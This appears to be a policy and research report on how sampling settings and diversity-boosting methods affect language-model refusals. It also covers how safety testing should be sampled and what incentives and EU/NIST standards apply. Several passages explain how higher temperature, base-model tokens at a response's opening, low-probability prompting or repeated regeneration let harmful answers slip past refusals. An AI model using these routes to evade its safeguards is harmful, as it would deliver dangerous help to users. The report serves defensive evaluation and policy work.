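The models usually gave several differently worded refusals. When asked for the quickest way to start a fire in a redwood forest, one model declined, warned that arson is illegal and asked the user to respect nature. This is the right kind of variety for a dangerous request because only the wording changes.

An app can make the output more unusual by asking only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%, but this optional feature could be riskier. It leads the model away from clichés when the prompt is for a harmless story. But the likely answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, so the same instruction could push the model towards complying. The refusal rates reported for the three versions in the table were measured without a threshold. A deployer who uses thresholds should test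 them on dangerous prompts first, or add the instruction only to prompts that a classifier labels as safe.

Verbalized Sampling is only a prompt, so it works with models whose temperature the provider has locked. Its main drawback is the extra text it generates. An app that shows one scene out of five pays for all five, though it can save the other four for when the user presses "regenerate". For long texts, the app could ask for five short premises and have the model develop only the chosen one.

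### Borrowing words from a base model

Base models write more varied text than aligned models but follow instructions badly. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the base and aligned versions of a model within a single response, using a simple rule to choose which version writes each word.

Under the most successful rule, the software first checks the aligned model's most likely next token. If that token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it, which helps keep the text well formed. Otherwise, the software checks the probability of the base model's most likely token. If that probability is below a threshold, say 20%, many continuations are plausible, so the base model writes the next word. If it is above the threshold, the aligned model does. Raising the threshold lets the base model write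 more of the words, which increases variety.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with versions of Llama 3 and Olmo 2 on open-ended requests, dialogue and stories. They report a combined improvement of 21.3% over the best earlier methods that don't require retraining, using 11 measures of variety and two of quality. Four expert raters found the method's sets of answers more varied than the aligned model's for 79.0% of the prompts in one test and 63.9% in another, and rated its answers higher for quality in both. The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the base model with a second aligned model, so the variety seems to come from the base model.

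Even with this improvement, most of the output was still fairly repetitive. On the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, 15% of the method's results from Llama 3.1 70B had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p at the same quality.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the method harmed mathematical accuracy and instruction following, but they reported no measurements of refusals or harmful output. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that more variety might amplify harmful output without safeguards, and they recommend standard content filtering. The warning is sensible, but a deployer cannot judge from it how large the risk is.

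Wang and colleagues found that the base model contributes most at the start of a response, where continuations are least certain. Refusal training mainly affects those same first tokens, and base models almost never refuse. On a dangerous prompt, the rule could therefore let the base model write the opening before the aligned model could refuse. The aligned model might still recover later. Sampled responses with odd openings often recovered in Howard and colleagues' tests, but in those tests the aligned model generated the whole response by itself.

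A deployer could first check whether the aligned model would refuse, and bring in the base model only if it wouldn't. This should restore most of the aligned model's refusals, although no one seems to have tried the combination. The base model might still produce harmful output in harmless conversations. Howard and colleagues found that at most 1.4% of samples on harmless prompts were harmful, but they measured this only for aligned models.

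The method also requires running two models, and customers of closed models usually can't get the base version. Even with access to both, they would need to pass a half-written response from one model to the other, and Anthropic and Google no longer allow this form of prefilling.

### Training a model to produce variety on request

Retraining addresses the cause of the sameness. *Forty Shades of Blue*, a paper from September 2026, uses mode-conditioned reinforcement learning, which it calls MoDA, to train a model to give varied answers when a line in the prompt asks for them and to behave normally otherwise.

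During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no description, so the model has to work out for itself how they should differ. The training then scores each answer i in the group:

reward_i = λ_q × quality_i + λ_d × pass_i × distance_i − penalties

Here λ_q and λ_d are fixed weights. The quality score comes from a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The distance is (1 − s) / 2, where s is the cosine similarity to the closest of the other five answers. "Pass" is 1 if the answer meets a minimum quality and 0 otherwise. To set that minimum for each prompt, the researchers scored five answers from the original model beforehand. The penalties discourage superficial ways of being different, such as switching languages or rambling. Training then makes answers with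 above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time. If one response compares time to a river and its closest neighbour is another river metaphor, with a similarity of 0.9, its distance is 0.05. A rubber band metaphor whose closest neighbour has a similarity of 0.5 has a distance of 0.25, so its reward for variety is five times as large. A string of random words might have a distance of 0.45, but it gets no reward because it fails the quality test. When the researchers removed the quality terms and rewarded only variety, the model's responses became extremely varied and its accuracy collapsed when it answered in a role.

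They trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 prompts, with its reasoning switched off. The table shows the average semantic distance between answers to the same prompt on four tasks that weren't in the training data.

| Task | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat requests | 0.132 | 0.482 |
| NoveltyBench, which includes creative writing | 0.224 | 0.470 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 0.144 | 0.547 |
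| Ideas for future research papers | 0.155 | 0.176 |

The best competing training method reached 0.274 on the chat requests. When the prompt gave the trained model no role, its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Most of the rise came from tests of science, common sense and truthfulness. Its scores in maths, general knowledge and instruction following changed little.

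One of the paper's examples is a request for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model named six different books, but four of them had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*), so its answers apparently followed a new pattern.

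With reasoning switched on, the distance on chat requests reached 0.909, a similarity of about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to entirely different requests. If the two scales are roughly comparable, some of these answers may have had little to do with the question. The NoveltyBench quality score also fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with reasoning on. More distance isn't always better, so a deployer would want people to read the answers before adopting the model.

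*Forty Shades of Blue* reports results for 11 tasks, none of which tests refusals or harmful output. It lists the risk of more varied unsafe answers as a limitation and suggests combining the varied mode with safeguards. It also presents the standard mode as a mitigation, since that mode keeps the model's general abilities. That argument is weaker for refusals, because both modes use the same retrained parameters and the capability tests don't show whether the standard mode still refuses as the model did before retraining.

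The variety reward could weaken refusals if the training prompts include dangerous ones. Six refusals that all begin "I'm sorry, but I can't" are very similar, so they earn almost nothing for variety. If one role complies instead, its answer differs from the rest and earns more, unless the quality model scores it below the minimum for being dangerous. The roles might also learn to refuse in different words, which would be harmless. A developer could remove the variety reward for every prompt that the original model refuses, and then test both modes on harmful requests.

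A newer training method, *PRISM* (2026), also aims to let a model produce variety on demand. The paper reports that this keeps a model exploring different solutions during further training in maths and coding. A model that keeps trying the same solution learns little from practice, so developers have a commercial reason, unrelated to fiction, to restore variety.

This kind of training suits locked interfaces well if the provider does it. The variety comes from a line in the prompt, so customers could get it at a fixed temperature of 1. An app that shows one answer at a time could assign a role at random without paying for extra drafts. Customers can't add this ability to a closed model themselves, but anyone with enough hardware can train it into an open-weight one.

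### How the methods compare

The figures in the table come from different tests, so they don't give a precise ranking of the methods. For the first two methods, "refusals kept" is the share of refusals under greedy decoding that remain at T = 2. For Verbalized Sampling, it is the share of harmful prompts refused.

| Method | Variety gained | Refusals kept | Cost | Works through a locked interface? |
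|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-gated decoding | Whatever the high temperature gives | 98.3%, against 91.9% without it | 2.2–4.3% more time | Only if the provider builds it in |
| Prompt classifier with greedy decoding | The same, except on flagged prompts | 95.3–97.5%, against 91.9% without it | 0.6–18.7% more time, and usually a second model | No, though it can still block prompts |
| Verbalized Sampling | 1.6 to 2.1 times as much | 97.5–97.9%, against 98.2% without it | Up to about five times the output if the app shows one answer in five | Yes |
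| Base-aligned collaboration | 21.3% better on variety and quality combined | Unknown | Two models running together | No |
| Mode-conditioned training | About 2.6 times the semantic distance, averaged over four tasks | Unknown | A training run | Yes, if the provider has trained the model this way |

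## Which incentives and standards would keep decoding settings safe?

A company that raises the temperature keeps any extra revenue but usually bears only part of the harm caused when the model refuses fewer dangerous requests. Liability, insurance and contracts can make the company bear more of that harm, and testing the model at the product's own settings would show how large the problem is. Existing standards do little to bring about either. The EU's safety code for advanced models never mentions temperature, and the main international advice on reporting sampling settings doesn't cover tests of refusals.

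### A simple model of the deployer's choice

A deployer that cares only about profit raises the temperature when

ΔR > s × ΔH

Here ΔR is the extra monthly revenue the deployer expects, ΔH is the expected extra harm from the change, in dollars, and s is the share of that harm the deployer has to pay for.

As a hypothetical example, a roleplay app receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month that its model would refuse under greedy decoding, and the company is considering raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5. In tests by Howard and colleagues, that change lost another 1.7 refusals per 100 on average, so the app would lose 17 a month. All the other figures are invented. If 30% of the lost refusals become harmful answers that reach a user, and each does $1,000 of damage on average, the added harm, ΔH, is $5,100 a month. The company expects $2,000 in extra subscriptions.

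Raising the temperature would leave the company and everyone else a combined $3,100 a month worse off. But if the company bears only 5% of the harm, its share is $255, so it raises the temperature anyway. It would leave the setting alone only if it bore more than 39% of the harm. The table shows how different pressures could change its decision.

| Pressure on the company | Added monthly cost | Raises the temperature? |
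|---|---|---|
| None beyond its 5% share | $255 | Yes |
| Liability: courts make it pay half the harm | $2,550 | No |
| Reputation: a 0.5% monthly risk of a scandal that costs $500,000 | $2,755 | No |
| Insurance: a $1,000 surcharge for settings above 1.2 | $1,255 | Yes |
| Contract: a 10% monthly risk that its host closes the account, at a cost of $30,000 | $3,255 | No |

Insurance fails here only because the surcharge is too small. A flat premium would be worse than no insurance, because the insurer would pay for the harm and the company would pay the same premium at every temperature.

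Liability can reduce harm without making the product less varied. If raising the temperature adds $5,100 in harm a month, an output filter that stops 90% of it would reduce the harm to $510. A company that bears 5% of the harm would avoid only $230 in liability by using the filter, so it wouldn't buy one for $600 a month. If it bore half, it would avoid $2,295, so it would buy the filter and still raise the temperature.

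Liability has weaknesses in practice. A small app company may go bankrupt before it pays for a serious injury. The company may also never see the harm. If the average of $1,000 means that one harmful answer in 1,000 does $1 million of damage, this app would produce such an answer about once every 16 years. Its managers could run it for a decade without seeing one and conclude that the setting was safe.

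It would also be hard to prove that a higher temperature caused a harmful answer. Of the requests that Howard and colleagues' models refused under greedy decoding, they failed to refuse 3.2% at T = 1 and 4.9% at T = 1.5, so the increase in temperature accounts for only about 35% of the refusals lost at T = 1.5. A claimant who had to show that the increase probably caused a particular answer would lose at T = 1.5, though perhaps not at T = 2, where the share is 60%. A rule that holds the company responsible for the harmful answer, whatever the setting, avoids this problem.

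Correcting deployers' revenue expectations may be an easier remedy. Readers notice little extra novelty in high-temperature stories, and incoherence may drive some of them away, so the true ΔR could be close to zero or negative for many fiction apps. But deployers act on the revenue they expect, and many guides still call temperature a creativity control. A company that showed half its users stories at T = 1 and the other half stories at T = 1.5 might find that it had no reason to risk the higher temperature.

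### What a single greedy response shows

A tester who runs each prompt once under greedy decoding sees only one of the many responses the model could give. Two models can therefore both refuse all 100 prompts in a greedy test, even if one gives 10 non-refusals per 1,000 requests at T = 1 and the other gives 300. A greedy test can also make a model look worse than it is, since the model may answer a prompt under greedy decoding but usually refuse it under sampling.

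*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a jailbreak prompt whose greedy response was safe according to both automatic filters and human inspection. Several of 16 sampled responses to the same prompt were harmful. The paper suggests that for some prompts, each sample may have a 1% to 10% chance of being harmful. Over 16 independent attempts, that gives a user a 15% to 81% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

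The paper also calculates an "illusion ratio" of around 100,000 for this prompt, but the size of that number means little because the measured greedy risk was zero. The researchers divided by one millionth instead, and a smaller substitute would have produced a larger ratio. They also chose the prompt because its greedy response was safe, so the example shows that a greedy test can miss a real risk, but not how often it does.

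A greedy score usually seems to be a fair guide to the average refusal rate. Even at T = 2, Howard and colleagues' models refused only 3.5 percentage points less often overall than under greedy decoding. But a greedy score is a poor guide to which prompts fail, and it is almost no help in predicting what happens when a user keeps pressing "regenerate".

### How many responses a test needs

Larsen recommends taking more samples as the temperature rises. For Llama 3.1 8B, he treated the most common label among a prompt's five responses at each temperature as correct, then calculated how often a smaller sample would have given the same label.

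| Responses per prompt | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

To be right more than 97% of the time, a tester needs one response under greedy decoding, three at a temperature of 0.3, and all five at 0.7 or 1. A tester who mixes temperatures needs ten. Five responses always agree with the label because the label is based on those same five, so the study can't show whether five are enough. It also has no figures for temperatures above 1, where a tester would presumably need more.

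The 98.7% for greedy decoding means that another greedy test would nearly always give the same label, but that label may not describe a product that samples at T = 1.

Using the most common label can also understate the risk. If a model refuses a request three times and complies twice, the prompt counts as refused, although a user would need only a few attempts to get an answer. Across Larsen's four models, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts needed was two.

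Ruling out such failures takes many more responses. After five refusals in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate for that prompt is below 45%. Ten refusals lower that limit to 26%, and 150 lower it to 2%. Testing every prompt this thoroughly makes sense only for the most dangerous subjects.

Estimating a product's average failure rate is much easier, because many prompts can make up for having few responses to each. With 12,000 prompts, one response per prompt and a failure rate of about 5%, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 percentage points. The tester still has to sample at the product's temperature, because collecting more responses with greedy decoding won't correct for any difference in failure rate between greedy decoding and sampling.

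A good report would include both an average and a measure of stability, as Prasad and Pal recommend for any safety claim at a raised temperature. The share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in ten attempts would be a useful second figure, since it reflects what a persistent user could get.

The report should also give the settings of the judge model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge Larsen used to compare all four models, ran at its default temperature of 1. When two of Qwen 2.5's responses to a prompt were identical, the judge gave them different labels 3.61% of the time. A change in a product's score could therefore come partly from random variation in the judge.

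Safety tests also need to cover temperatures below the default. *Q-resafe* (2025), a paper on the safety of compressed models, generated 49 responses to each request with different combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k. In one example, lowering the temperature from the default of 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe response into an unsafe one. This single result could be due to chance, but testing only at higher temperatures would have missed it.

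Small companies can afford these tests. Larsen used 876 prompts and allowed up to 512 tokens per response, so five responses per prompt total at most 2.2 million tokens. At $0.73 per million tokens, the median price in the OpenRouter study, that costs less than $2. Generating 150 responses per prompt would cost about $50. The judge and the staff time would cost more, particularly if people check a sample of the labels, but the total is small for a company with paying subscribers.

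### What benchmarks and testing guides ask for

AILuminate is a widely known safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, testers send prompts to a "system under test" and record its responses, and specialised evaluator models decide which responses break the guidelines. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for official tests.

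AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), a report on the launch of the MLCommons benchmark, lists the limitations MLCommons acknowledged, including significant uncertainty from temperature-based variation in responses. The first version also tested only single exchanges, which makes it a weak guide to roleplay with hundreds of messages. A grade applies to a system as it was set up for the test, so a deployer who runs the same model at T = 1.5 shouldn't advertise that grade without checking that it still holds.

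The most specific advice on decoding comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. The network asks evaluators to document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k. It recommends several trials per item, conditions close to real use, and worst-case statistics when the purpose is to assess risk. It also warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

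A tester who followed all of this would avoid most of the mistakes described above. But the document mainly covers capability tests, such as whether a model can answer hard science questions. It explicitly excludes refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Evaluators can still apply the same practices to refusals, but a company that skips them in its refusal tests hasn't departed from the guidance.

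The network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the January 2026 draft as a set of preliminary practices for voluntary adoption. The draft's main audience includes deployers, developers and outside evaluators, so a company that runs a writing app could use it directly. A companion NIST publication, AI 800-3, offers statistical methods for stating how uncertain a benchmark score is and demonstrates them on three capability benchmarks.

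A more recent US proposal could matter more to deployers. In August 2026, NIST (2026) published AI 200-2, a draft framework for evaluations tailored to an organisation's own use of AI, and accepted comments until 6 October. Decoding settings need tailored evaluation because the provider can't know which temperature and instructions each app will use. NIST guidance doesn't bind private companies by itself, so the framework would affect the incentive model only if customers, insurers or courts began to treat it as the normal standard of care.

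Developers already sample repeatedly when they test for dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their tests. It records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under pass@5, a model succeeds if any of its five attempts does. The same rule would suit refusal tests, where a model would fail if any of its five answers were harmful. However, a deployer cannot work out the temperature the developer used from the token limit or the number of attempts.

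### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter never mentions temperature, sampling or decoding. Several of its general requirements could still cover them:

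- **Realistic conditions:** evaluations must match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, taking into account the products it knows about. The examples are tools and scaffolding (the software around a model), but a provider that knows writing apps run its model at T = 1.3 has good reason to test it there.
- **Capable attackers:** evaluations must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its decoding settings, so a test that uses only the recommended ones arguably falls short.
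- **Rigour:** the chapter's examples of good practice include large enough samples, disclosure of "environmental parameters" and repeated runs under different conditions.
- **Updates:** providers must revise their report to the EU's AI Office if a material change in the model's use or capabilities undermines their case that the risk is acceptable.

The requirement to match capable attackers is probably the most useful for open-weight models, because researchers showed in 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone can defeat refusals. But this is an interpretation, and a provider could argue that raising its recommended temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 isn't a material change. The AI Office could settle the question by naming decoding settings in its guidance.

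The chapter also addresses much larger dangers than most lost refusals in a writing app. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A character that encourages one user to self-harm may fall outside all four, although a provider can identify further systemic risks. The European Commission expects the chapter to apply to only a few providers.

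Even if a provider tests several temperatures, its customers may never see the results. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the provider has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A deployer that wants to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests at T = 1.3 would probably have to ask the provider or run the test itself.

### Whether changing the temperature makes a deployer a provider

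A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

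Changing the temperature uses no training computation, so it falls far below the threshold, which would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁵. Even a roleplay company that fine-tunes a model on thousands of stories would normally stay far below it, and the Commission expects that few modifications currently reach it. The guidelines don't discuss decoding settings, and they describe modifications as typically involving training on more data.

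The threshold is a sensible way to protect small developers from heavy paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how refusals change. A few hundred training examples can change how a model responds to dangerous requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* concluded that the lost safety seemed to come mainly from the content or format of the training data, so the amount of computation would not have revealed the problem.

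A deployer may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product rather than the model inside it. The guidelines cover only models. They aren't legally binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce model providers' duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

The guidelines also affect what an open-weight provider can put in its licence. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties only if the licence lets people use the model without restrictions, apart from terms about attribution and redistribution. A provider that banned temperatures above 1.2 in its licence would therefore probably lose the exemption, but it could recommend the same limit without losing it. Providers of the most advanced open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption,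 so adding a ban wouldn't change their duties.

### Comparing the options

The table compares five ways to reduce the risk.

| Option | Who could enforce it | Cost to creative users and researchers | Reach over open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at the settings actually used | Hosts, insurers and business customers; the AI Office for the largest providers | Small, since it bans nothing | Any company that sells a product, but not private users |
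| Publish a tested range | The provider publishes it; hosts or insurers could require it | Small, if it stays a recommendation | Travels with the model, but users can ignore it |
| Cap the temperature at the host | The host | Low for most fiction, high for some research | Only on that host |
| Test again when settings change | Hosts and insurers; the AI Office for providers | Some delay before each change | Same as testing |
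| Filter prompts and answers | Providers and hosts | Mistaken blocks, especially in dark fiction | Only where a host or deployer runs the filter |

Testing at the product's settings should come first, because the other measures depend on the results. A host could require companies whose apps have large audiences to report each app's refusal rate, the number of samples and the exact settings. The test should use the app's real instructions and some long conversations, since wording can affect refusals more than temperature. Companies would have an incentive to choose easy prompts, so the host or an independent tester should keep some prompts private, as MLCommons does.

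If providers published the range of decoding settings they had tested, small deployers would not have to start from nothing. A provider might state that it tested refusals up to T = 1.3 with a top-p of 0.95, and give the results. The range has to include the truncation setting, because a temperature that is safe with a strict cut-off may not be safe without one. Open-weight providers already publish recommended values in a configuration file that hosting software reads. They could add the tested limits there, and the software could warn anyone who exceeds them. For closed models, the limits could go in the documentation, including instructions for use, that the AI Act requires providers to give companies building on their models.

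The range would apply only to the version the provider tested, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Anyone who fine-tunes the model for roleplay would need to repeat the test.

Hosts can easily enforce a cap on temperature, but it would also block some legitimate uses. A cap of 1.2 would rarely affect novelists, because the temperatures usually recommended for fiction are lower. But it would stop a chemist from generating molecules at 1.5 and a safety researcher from measuring how many refusals a model loses at 2, so a host would need to make exceptions for them. A cap on temperature alone also does not prevent loose truncation or repeated attempts. Hosts have little reason to adopt a cap, because they earn the same per token at any temperature and customers who object can move to a competitor.

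Retesting after each change matters because settings can change without anyone deciding to take a risk. A writing app may inherit a new default when it switches models, or lose its truncation when an intermediary sends its requests to another host. The app should log the settings the model actually used and repeat a short test when they change. If users can adjust a setting with a slider, the company could test the top, middle and bottom once and let users move freely between them, since a full test after every adjustment would be wasteful.

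Filters reduce the most harm because they also catch responses to the many dangerous requests that a model answers at every temperature. The EU code lists filtering inputs and outputs among its examples of safety measures. It also requires such measures to hold up under attack, which would be a reason to test filters on high-temperature text too. The main drawback is that filters may block harmless scenes by writers of crime, war and horror because they resemble real threats. A host could reduce this problem by blocking only answers that contain usable instructions and by letting writers appeal mistakes.

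None of these measures controls a person who runs an open-weight model at home, because that person can remove the filter as easily as change the temperature. The provider can reduce this risk mainly before release, by testing the model across a wide range of settings and withholding the weights if the tests show it is too dangerous. Companies that sell subscriptions are easier to control, because they usually depend on a host, a payment processor or an insurer, any of which can ask for test results.
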